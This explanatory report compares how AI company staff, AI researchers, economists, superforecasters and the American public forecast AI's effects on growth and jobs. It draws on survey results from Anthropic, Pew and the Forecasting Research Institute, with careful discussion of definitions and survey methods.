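# Why technology workers, economists and people in finance expect different things from transformative AI, and what surveys show

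## What is being compared: kinds of belief and groups of experts

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) generally expect it to change work and the economy sooner, and by more, than economists, people in finance and most other workers do. They also disagree about jobs and wages, but the gap is easiest to see in forecasts of economic growth, the yearly rise in what a country produces. The United States economy now grows by roughly 2% a year. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push the rate to about 10–15%. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote his figure and reply that 4–5% would be a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and already massive. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital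 combined) by at most 0.71% over a decade, or about 0.07% a year. His estimate is near the bottom of the published ones that Cunningham (2025) collected in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*.

Technology workers, economists and people in finance are looking at the same technology, and even the sceptics are often impressed by it. Moll and Imas, for example, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Some of that spread is real disagreement about the future, but some arises because people use the same words to mean different things or compare different kinds of forecast.

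### What "transformative" means

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky wrote in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *Transformative AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the term refers to AI's effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work) and "superintelligence" refer to its abilities. Karnofsky wanted the broader term because an AI system might transform the economy while still lacking many human abilities.

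Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. They tend to imagine a smaller change than he intended, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to one. To show the size he had in mind, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

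Some researchers set a numerical threshold for growth. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines "explosive growth" as ten times that rate, 30% a year, which would double the economy every two to three years. His colleague Ajeya Cotra, in a draft report for Open Philanthropy, counts AI as transformative if it drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year. Amodei's 10–15% would fall below that range, although Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model of the US economy, treats 15% a year as its "extreme" scenario and as without precedent.

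Other definitions are based only on what machines could do, leaving out the economic effect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI as a set of algorithms with which unaided machines can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, and which would fully automate human labour "if implemented". Under this definition, unlike Karnofsky's, transformative AI could exist while hardly anyone used it.

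The definition of transformative AI can determine the forecast. The estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) rests on a definition that the paper calls stringent, under which many amazing things would not count. The paper also describes important steps towards AGI as likely by 2043, and transformative AGI itself as rather likely by 2100. An engineer who says "probably within ten years" may disagree with the paper's estimate or may be thinking of a different event. A survey question that uses the word "transformative" without a threshold can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

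### Five beliefs that are easy to confuse

A person described as "optimistic about AI" might hold any of five beliefs:

- AI is good, on balance, for people.
- AI will become very capable.
- It will do so soon.
- People and firms will use it widely.
- It will change the economy greatly.

Someone can hold almost any of these beliefs without the others. The last four cover most of the sequence from capability (what AI can do) through adoption (how far people and firms use it) to impact (how that use changes output, jobs and incomes), and timing matters at every stage.

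AI can become more capable without being widely adopted. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) says that the economic effect will be minimal if nobody uses what models can do. In the "substantial" scenario of Anthropic's model, AI is capable of half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most knowledge tasks without it.

AI can also be widely adopted without having much impact. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse. AI may chart her patients' vital signs and order the ward's supplies, but it cannot bathe a patient. A hospital could therefore use AI on every ward while the number of patients it can treat still depends mostly on work that AI does not do.

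Any forecast of AI's economic effects depends on both how the technology develops and how people respond to it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that these descriptions covered only capabilities, since regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use. They counted an ability as "achieved" only if AI could do the job as cheaply and reliably as humans do today, a standard that an impressive demonstration may not meet. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) similarly ask whether people disagree about how quickly AI will improve or about how that improvement will translate into economic results.

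People who otherwise agree can differ about timing. Moll and Imas limit their argument to the next 10 to 15 years and decline to argue about what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so a reader who expects explosive growth in 2070 does not disagree with them.

People who expect AI to have huge effects may not agree on whether those effects will be good. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, consider both the possibility that transformative AI could speed up growth and the possibility that it could threaten human extinction if its aims diverged from human values. Hope and fear can also coexist in the same person, as they mostly did in the interviews behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, whose subjects all used the company's AI model Claude. For example, a lawyer in Israel valued AI for reviewing contracts but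 worried that he was losing the ability to read by himself.

The same person can correctly be classed as an enthusiast in a survey about AI use and as a sceptic in a survey about economic growth. A hypothetical trader might use AI every day to digest company filings and write code, yet expect the economy to keep growing by 2% a year. His expectation is consistent with his use of AI. If AI doubles the output of work like his, and such work makes up 1% of the economy, national output rises once, by about 1%. Spread over ten years, that is about a tenth of a percentage point a year, too little to notice in the national accounts.

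Suppose an employee of an AI company expects AI to outperform her at her own job within a few years and cause upheaval across the economy, and she dreads it. A poll asking whether AI will do more good than harm would count her as a pessimist, but her forecast for economic growth in 2035 would be among the highest in a survey. She is afraid because she expects such a large change, so it would be wrong to infer from her pessimism that she expects low growth.

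### Who the groups are, and what they see

Groups of experts differ in what they observe directly, and each has to take a good deal on trust.

| Group | Sees first-hand | Mostly learns from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff (employees of firms that build frontier AI models, the most advanced ones) | New models, sometimes before release; heavy use of AI in research and coding | How hospitals, builders or banks take up a new tool |
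| AI researchers, in universities and elsewhere | Methods, experiments, test results | Unreleased models, unless they work at an AI company; use outside research |
| Other technology workers | AI tools in everyday software work | What the next models will do; work outside software |
| Academic economists | Data on growth and jobs; the record of how earlier technologies spread | The newest AI systems at full stretch |
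| People in finance (banks, insurers, funds, trading firms) | Markets, lending, trading; AI under their own firms' rules | AI research; adoption in firms they do not follow |
| Finance chiefs of other companies | Their own firm's budget, hiring plans and spending on AI | Financial markets as a trade; other firms' results |
| Superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) | How often their own past predictions came true | Most technical and economic detail |
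| The public | Their own jobs and their own use of AI | Nearly everything else |

Labels in published surveys seldom match these groups exactly. The "AI experts" in the survey by Karger and colleagues were 27 people from companies that develop or apply frontier models and 25 policy specialists, most of them from think tanks and research institutions, so nearly half do not build AI. In Semafor's newsletter, Chivers listed the survey's experts as "tech workers, economists, and professional forecasters", leaving out the policy specialists.

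The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calls the economists surveyed "69 leading economists". Of these, 24 came from the pool working on AI, 43 from the pool working on growth and technological change, and two from the pool of well-known names such as Nobel laureates. The 69 economists were younger and less experienced than those the researchers had set out to reach, and had fewer publications in top journals. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and continent to correct for part of this, but they could not correct for willingness to take part. Of the 4,866 experts of all kinds they contacted, 147 completed the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. Experts willing to spend that long on a survey about AI, even a paid one, may well think about AI differently from those who are not.

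Superforecasters earned their title either by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or by making very accurate forecasts on the website Good Judgment Open. This is good evidence of their judgement on geopolitical questions, but weaker evidence of their judgement on economic growth in 2050, on which nobody has a record yet.

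The survey by Karger and colleagues had no finance group, so it cannot show what people in finance think. Surveys of chief financial officers usually can't fill that gap, because a CFO may work in another industry. The finance chief of a software company, for example, spends the week on budgets, hiring and computing costs. She does not price bonds, underwrite insurance or trade against rivals who have the same tools. If AI impresses her, the likely reason is that her company's engineers write code faster with it. Counting her as a finance respondent would therefore record the software industry's experience as that of finance. Her answer is still good evidence about how firms plan to spend and hire.

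Sorting by employer solves most of this but leaves some awkward cases. An engineer who builds trading systems at a fund is in finance by employer but in technology by occupation. The economists at Goldman Sachs work for a bank, and in 2023 they estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth (growth in output per hour or per worker) once businesses had widely adopted it. That is about twenty times Acemoglu's figure for total factor productivity, and the difference between the two measures is far too small to explain the gap. Academic economists also disagree among themselves. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that the world may be facing "the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution".

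### Kinds of forecast

An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including how fast AI may advance. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what would follow from a stated level of AI progress. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 50% chance of slow AI progress, with growth of 2% a year; a 40% chance of moderate progress, with 2.5%; and a 10% chance of rapid progress, with 6%. Weighting each rate by its probability gives 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6, so her unconditional forecast is 2.6%. This sum is exact for averages but only approximate for the "best guesses" that surveys usually collect. Her conditional forecast for rapid progress is 6%, and a headline could accurately quote either figure.

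Four colleagues give unconditional forecasts of 1.8%, 2.2%, 3.1% and 12%. The median, or middle value, of all five forecasts is 2.6%. The average is 4.3% because the 12% forecast pulls it up. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, runs from 2.2% to 3.1%. Researchers report medians so that a few extreme answers do not dominate the result, but a median alone does not reveal that one colleague expects 12%.

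The interquartile range measures how far people disagree with one another, and a group can agree closely on its best guess while every member is very unsure. To measure each person's uncertainty, researchers ask every respondent for a 10th and a 90th percentile. An economist who gives 1% and 5% for growth sees one chance in ten that it falls below 1% and one in ten that it exceeds 5%.

An implied forecast is one that researchers calculate by putting a person's answers to other questions into an economic model. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults what AI can and will do, how much people will use it, how much it will do by itself, how much more productive it makes them, and how long displaced workers need to find a new job. In the company's model, the typical answers imply an economy 10% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. That adds about 2.4 percentage points a year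 to ordinary growth over four years. Some months earlier, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for their growth forecasts, and the median was total growth of 2.4% a year up to 2030.

The samples and dates differ, but the method probably explains much of the gap. Few people work out what their views about office tasks would mean for national output. The model calculates this from their views using assumptions that leave out policy responses and business cycles, so an implied forecast reflects the modellers' beliefs as well as the respondents'.

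The range from 0.1% to 30% mixes different kinds of claims. Acemoglu's figure, at the low end, is his own estimate of what AI will do within ten years. The 18% annual growth that Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024 is conditional on AI automating all work within 20 years. (AI Frontiers says the two figures differ 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with a yearly rate. The yearly rates differ about 250-fold.) The 30% comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, run with its default settings. Cunningham records that the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict that the US economy will grow that fast over the next ten years.

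## How far AI company staff and AI researchers stand from the public

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults, and Sacher and colleagues put nearly the same questions to 1,334 of the company's employees. The two groups largely agree about what AI can do today but disagree widely about what it will be able to do by 2030. Among the employees, 91% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then, compared with 39% of the adults. Because both groups answered similarly worded questions in the same month, this comparison is far more reliable than one between a public poll and remarks by AI executives.

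The survey comes from an interested party. One of its five authors, Peter McCrory, is Anthropic's chief economist. Two others, Charles Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, are outside academics, though Korinek also advises the company on economics.

### How Anthropic ran the survey

The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the adults online between 11 and 23 August, using a panel that people join by choice. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the survey report and its appendix, reports 16,395 completed questionnaires. The researchers removed repeat respondents, which left 10,980 people, and weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, race and ethnicity, education, region and household income.

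Weighting can correct for a shortage of, say, older people without degrees, but not for differences between people who join online panels and people of the same age and education who don't. The panel also leaves out adults who don't use the internet. If panel members are more comfortable with software than the average American, they may also expect more from AI, in which case the true gap between the public and Anthropic's staff would be somewhat wider than the measured one.

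Anthropic polled its own employees from 9 to 12 August. The 1,334 who answered came from every department, so they are not all researchers or engineers. The results are unweighted, so they describe the employees who chose to respond. The report says these are personal expectations, not the company's plans or official forecast.

Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the staff answered about 2030. Comparisons for 2030 therefore use only about 5,500 of the adults, which is still plenty to detect gaps this wide.

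The adults could also answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The percentages exclude those answers, so the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery are 39% of the people who expressed a view. If 21% had no view on this question, the highest rate for any question, those expecting a discovery would make up about 31% of everyone asked. Even if every undecided person leaned towards yes, the share would be about 52%, still far below 91%. Excluding the undecided therefore can't explain the gap, but it does hide how many Americans have no settled expectation. Staff had no "don't know" option, although they could skip a question.

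Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in the second half of September. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. Chance would not usually produce a five-point change in samples of this size, so either opinion moved within weeks or the two samples differed in a way that weighting did not correct.

### Where staff and the public disagree

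| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Share of my working hours that AI will be able to cover by 2030 (average) | 28%, among people with jobs | 75% |
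| US unemployment in 2030 | Most workers: about 8% or lower | Most: above 12% |

The Nobel question is the hardest of eight about AI capability, the first of which is about writing an everyday email. Respondents judged when AI could do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it, so their disagreement is about the technology rather than its adoption.

A question with a fixed date can exaggerate such a disagreement. If most staff expected the first Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and most of the public expected it in 2032, most staff would say yes to "by 2030" and most of the public would say no, even though the two groups were only three years apart. The answers could look the same if the public instead expected it in 2060, or never. The 52-point gap shows that a much larger share of staff than of adults expects the discovery within about four years.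 It doesn't show how much later the other adults expect it, which matters a great deal for forecasts of the 2030s and 2040s.

Only 5% of workers expect AI to be able to do most of their job, but the public's expectations are not low. On average, the public expects that AI could take over 28% of working hours by 2030, which is about 11 hours of a 40-hour week, or more than a full working day. The staff's average of 75% comes to 30 hours.

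On time savings, people report what they have already seen. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues describe this as a difference in gains "on the tasks it is well-suited for", so the answers don't apply to a whole job. If AI cuts such tasks to a quarter of their former length, a worker who spends four hours a week on them saves three hours, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week. A worker who spends 20 hours a week on them saves 15 hours, or 37.5%. Two people who report the same fourfold speed-up can therefore have very different reasons to expect AI to change the economy.

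Staff also expect AI to take over most of the work of building AI. Their median estimate is that AI will be able to do 95% of the work needed to develop a new model by the end of 2030, according to IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查：大多数员工相信到2030年AI能完成至少八成工作* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story about the survey. If people still had to do the other 5% at today's pace, development could go at most 20 times faster, however quickly AI did its share.

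In Anthropic's economic model, the typical staff member's answers imply growth in 2030 about three times as fast as the typical adult's do.

### Where they agree

AI company staff and the public give similar answers about what AI can already do, but they expect it to improve at different rates. This difference can't be explained by most Americans not having noticed how good AI has become.

People who agree about what AI can do today can still report very different time savings, because the savings depend on more than whether AI can do a task as well as a professional. An accountant who gets a good draft from AI may still have to move figures between two old programs and check every line before a client sees it. Anthropic, by contrast, has "thoroughly molded its workflows around AI", according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). The staff may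 also have different tasks in mind, since many of them write code.

In both groups, people who think AI will be able to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment in the country. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the lines fitted to the two groups' answers have nearly the same slope. As an invented example, if each extra ten percentage points of automation in one's own job went with one extra point of expected unemployment, moving from the public's average of 28% to the staff's 75% would add nearly five points. Much of the difference between "about 8% or lower" and "above 12%" could therefore come from different expectations about automation, with no disagreement about how labour markets work. Unemployment at the time of the survey was 4.2%.

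Sacher and colleagues therefore doubt that the two groups hold different theories of the labour market, and think they have had different experiences of what AI can do. The matching slopes give this some support, but some people choose high numbers whatever the question, and a group of such people would show a link between any two answers even if they had no theory. It is also questionable to infer national unemployment from personal experience of AI, particularly for staff. An engineer at an AI company who sees AI taking over most of her job has learned something about software engineering, but much less about bus driving or nursing, which count for more in the national unemployment rate.

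### How much of the gap comes from people's jobs

Two of the widest gaps in the survey are on questions about the respondent's own work. Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers, whereas a far larger share of American workers do physical or service jobs, so the two groups could give different answers even if they agreed completely about AI.

People who expect the same progress in AI can still give very different estimates of how much of their own job it could do. If everyone believed that by 2030 AI will be able to do 80% of all desk work and 10% of all physical work, a lorry driver who spends 10% of his time on paperwork would answer 17%, and an engineer who spends 95% of her time at a desk would answer 76.5%. These hypothetical answers are further apart than the real averages of 28% and 75%.

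Expectations vary by occupation. IT之家 reports that workers in trades, production and transport expect AI to be able to take on the smallest share of their work by 2030. People in technology, people in business and finance, and Anthropic's staff expect it to take on more. The report gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how close the expectations of software engineers elsewhere are to those of engineers at Anthropic. Comparing these two groups would be the most useful, because they do roughly the same job and differ mainly in beliefs and working conditions.

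The ranking is weak evidence against the idea that people in finance doubt AI can do their kind of work. They fall on the same side as technology workers, opposite drivers and machine operators. However, a combined "business and finance" category can include personnel managers and company bookkeepers as well as bond traders. The ranking also covers only what AI could do in respondents' own jobs, so it doesn't show what people in finance expect for national growth or their funds' returns.

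The Nobel question avoids this difficulty because everyone is predicting the same event. A driver and an engineer who agreed about AI should give the same answer, whatever their jobs. The gap between 39% and 91% is therefore the survey's best evidence that staff and the public disagree about the future of the technology. The gap between 5% and "over half" reflects both that disagreement and the difference between their jobs.

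### What one company's staff can stand for

Sacher and colleagues chose Anthropic's staff because people who build and use frontier AI every day can show how those closest to the technology see the future. McCrory goes further. He estimates that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens inside the company may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere.

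By August 2026, according to Wilmers and colleagues, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company's staff produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The researchers also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Zhou reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and that entry-level jobs fell from 27% to 9% of technical hiring.

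Staff at an AI company that has reorganised itself around AI have seen effects of the technology that few other workers have. Their answers on time savings, for instance, are good evidence that very large savings are already possible in such a company, even if no other company has yet managed them.

They have also seen some of the limits. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some staff now spend their time building tools to keep track of agents, work that hardly existed before. If the same happens elsewhere, output will grow much more slowly than the number of hours AI works.

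McCrory's year and a half is Anthropic's lead over the average of the whole economy, and its lead over particular industries can differ. Many software companies could plausibly resemble today's Anthropic by early 2028. Hospitals and building firms may never work that way, because they have to deal with patients, sites, equipment and regulators that an AI company doesn't have. Anthropic also makes the product, so its staff have larger AI budgets than most workers and often use models that nobody outside can buy yet.

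The 1,334 employees also don't represent the AI industry as a whole, because they all work at Anthropic, and people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Chinese laboratories may see things differently. The "AI experts" that Karger and colleagues surveyed included 27 people from several companies, a broader but much smaller sample. Anthropic's staff represent technology workers in general even less well, since most technology workers use AI models but have never helped build one.

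None of this shows whether the staff are right about 2030. They might have good reasons for expecting so much, or the kind of people who join an AI company might have expected it anyway.

### A different gap: enthusiasm

Before Anthropic's survey, the best-known comparison of insiders and the public was *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025 by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts at around the same time. It found the experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences, so they include university researchers as well as people from companies. The adults come from a panel that Pew recruits at random, mainly by post, so they represent the public better than a panel that anyone can join. The experts' answers, like those of Anthropic's staff,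 represent only the people who replied.

| Over the next 20 years | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States | 17% | 56% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 21% | 69% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |

The first three rows measure whether people think AI will do good, not how much good they expect. An expert who expects AI to raise output by 1% over 20 years and one who expects it to double output would both call its effect on the economy positive. These percentages therefore can't be turned into a growth forecast, although people often cite them as if insiders had predicted more growth.

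Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the results with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. The summary of their conversation calls the difference between the public and AI insiders "night and day". It attributes the public's apprehension to fears that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. People with these fears probably don't expect AI to fizzle out.

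Pew's and Anthropic's results on jobs point in different directions, but both can be true because the surveys asked different groups different questions. In Pew's survey, the public was much more likely than the experts to expect fewer jobs. In Anthropic's, the staff were the more pessimistic group, and most of them expected unemployment above 12%. Pew's experts included many academics, while Anthropic's respondents all worked for one frontier AI company. Pew asked about the number of jobs over 20 years, while Anthropic asked about the unemployment rate in 2030. A person could expect high unemployment for a few years around 2030 and plenty of new jobs by 2044. The surveys were also two years apart, and some experts who were relaxed about jobs in 2024 may have changed their minds after the rapid progress since then.

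Whether the common claim that insiders are "more optimistic about jobs" holds therefore depends on which insiders were asked, and when. Anthropic's staff expect much more from AI than the public does, but they also expect worse unemployment.

Pew's experts disagreed among themselves. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. That 27-point gap is more than half as wide as the one between experts and the public, even though these men and women do similar work and attend the same conferences. Trust also varied by employer. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. That question was about the companies' conduct, so the difference does not show that academics expect slower progress or a smaller economic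 effect.

### The public since 2024

Public enthusiasm was low when Pew made its comparison, and has not recovered. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) reports that only 9% of American adults said they were mainly excited about the spread of AI in June 2026. The largest change was among people under 30, 73% of whom expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. That brought them roughly level with people aged 30 to 64. For the first time, a majority of people under 30 (55%) were more concerned than excited. Young adults had been the least worried about jobs, so distrust among people who never took to new technology can't fully explain the change.

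Other polls have found similar views. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. Losing jobs to AI was the most common fear in every state, shared by 64% of respondents overall. Dependence on AI for thinking came second, at 56%. Yet 48% placed cures for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, so they presumably think it could have large effects.

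Respondents to an October 2026 poll expected AI to make the economy grow faster but doubted that it would bring jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). The news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience combined the answers of more than 7,300 adults to six statements about AI into an index, which stood at 42 out of 100, more negative than positive. Someone with these expectations might dislike AI and still agree with Anthropic's staff about the direction of its effects. They would disagree about the size and speed of those effects, which an index of sentiment does not measure.

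### What AI researchers expected

Researchers who publish on AI are a much broader group than the staff of one company. The best-known survey of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

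A similar survey about a year earlier had put that date at 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the researchers' combined estimate moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Anyone who quotes 2047 today as "what AI researchers think" is assuming that the estimate hasn't changed after three more years of much faster progress.

Grace and colleagues also found that the wording of a question could matter more than this shift. They asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the answer for tasks. Both versions told respondents to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption, so delays in putting AI to use should not account for the difference. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably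 do every occupation. Yet even specialists seem to imagine something harder when asked about whole jobs than when asked about tasks. If Grace and colleagues had put one version to researchers and the other to the public, they would have measured a gap of decades even if the two groups agreed.

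## AI experts and economists: do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

AI experts and economists disagree mainly about AI's long-run effect on the economy, whereas Anthropic's employees and the American public disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. When Karger and colleagues put the same questions to AI experts and economists, the two groups gave almost the same odds of rapid AI progress by 2030. If progress is rapid, economists expect growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and AI experts expect 5.3%.

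Cunningham had compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded the opposite, that people disagree about growth because they disagree about AI. If he is right, economists and AI experts should converge as they see what each new model can do. If Karger and colleagues are right, even a very impressive model might not narrow the disagreement, and only data on output and jobs would.

### How the survey worked

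The survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026. It included 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

AI company staff were especially hard to recruit. The researchers sent them about 2,200 invitations, a figure that may count some people twice, and 30 finished the survey. Completion rates were 70% among invited superforecasters and 29% among invited members of the public.

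The researchers paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work, and superforecasters $60 an hour. Members of the public received a flat fee of $30, later raised to $40, which gave them less reason to take their time. The researchers also offered prizes for the most insightful explanations. Prizes for accuracy would have been hard to arrange because nobody will know the growth rate of the late 2040s for another two decades.

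Every respondent considered the same three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

| Scenario | Software | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive |
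| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance software engineer | Finishes years of research in months or days | Help in any home or factory in the world |

The rapid scenario also includes AI that can do the job of a highly competent chief executive and write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents estimated the probability that an expert panel would pick each scenario as the best overall match for the real world. They then forecast growth, jobs and inequality, first taking everything into account, and next assuming each scenario in turn.

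### Similar odds, different consequences

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Average probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
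| Growth to 2030, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth to 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The growth figures are medians for average yearly growth over the five years before the stated date, so "2030" means 2025 to 2029 and "2050" means 2045 to 2049.

Economists as a group expect about as much AI progress as AI experts do, and both groups gave moderate or rapid progress a probability of about 62%. But individual economists differ a lot. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

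A rough calculation suggests that the two groups' growth forecasts differ mainly because they expect different growth from the same AI progress. For the late 2040s, economists expect growth of 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting these figures by the average probability economists give each scenario produces growth of about 2.6%. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead still gives about 2.6%. The result rises to about 3.6% if the economists' probabilities are combined with the AI experts' growth forecasts (2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3%). Medians do not combine exactly like this, and the AI experts' own unconditional median is only 3.0%, but the error is too small to reverse the comparison.

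The gap between the economists' median of 3.5% and the AI experts' 5.3% is imprecise, because only 47 AI experts answered the question. The 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 4.0% for the economists' median and 3.5% to 7.0% for the AI experts'. AI experts also disagree with one another much more than economists do. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of AI experts expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, whereas three-quarters of economists expect 4.5% or less. A second survey found a similar gap, which makes it less likely that the first was due to chance. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys a standing group of experts about AI every month, the median was 4.0% for 54 economists and 6.0% for 126 AI experts.

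An unconditional forecast of 2.5% is close to the 2.4% a year by which the economy grew from 2021 to 2025, but it doesn't necessarily mean that AI will change nothing, because most other forecasters expect growth to slow. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' figure for 2025–2029 with nine other projections. Eight of these are between 1.9% and 2.1%, including those of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office, the International Monetary Fund, Goldman Sachs, Deloitte and the Conference Board, a business research group. Only the White House's Office of Management and Budget expects faster growth than the economists do, at 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the economists forecast 2.5%, while the only two other projections that reach that far are 1.3% and 1.6%.

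The economists seem to attribute about half a percentage point of growth a year to AI. If AI progress is slow, they expect annual growth of 2.0% up to 2030, which is close to the official forecasts. The Goldman Sachs and Deloitte figures are baseline projections for the whole economy, so they don't show that either firm expects less from AI than academics do. Deloitte also publishes an upside scenario. Some of the nine projections are for potential growth, the rate the economy could sustain, rather than actual growth.

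Growth of 3.5% would still make a large difference, doubling the economy in 20 years instead of 28. The researchers calculate that the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 under the rapid scenario than under the unconditional forecast. But the United States has grown that fast before, averaging about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. Economists who imagine machines that outperform people at most mental and physical tasks therefore forecast a return to something like the post-war boom. No group's median forecast is close to the 30% a year that Davidson calls explosive growth.

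### Why economists expect modest growth

When economists explained why impressive AI might bring only modest growth, they most often said that it would spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably, and economists expect the same of AI. Consistent with this, they expect generative AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even if progress is so rapid that AI outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, they expect it to assist with only 24%.

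Another common reason was the time it takes to build things. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first," and also expected regulation to slow progress. Others mentioned shortages of chips and energy.

Many economists also cited trends that have little to do with AI, such as an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change. A forecast of total growth therefore doesn't measure what someone expects from AI. An economist who expects AI to add a percentage point to growth and these trends to subtract one would forecast no change in the growth rate.

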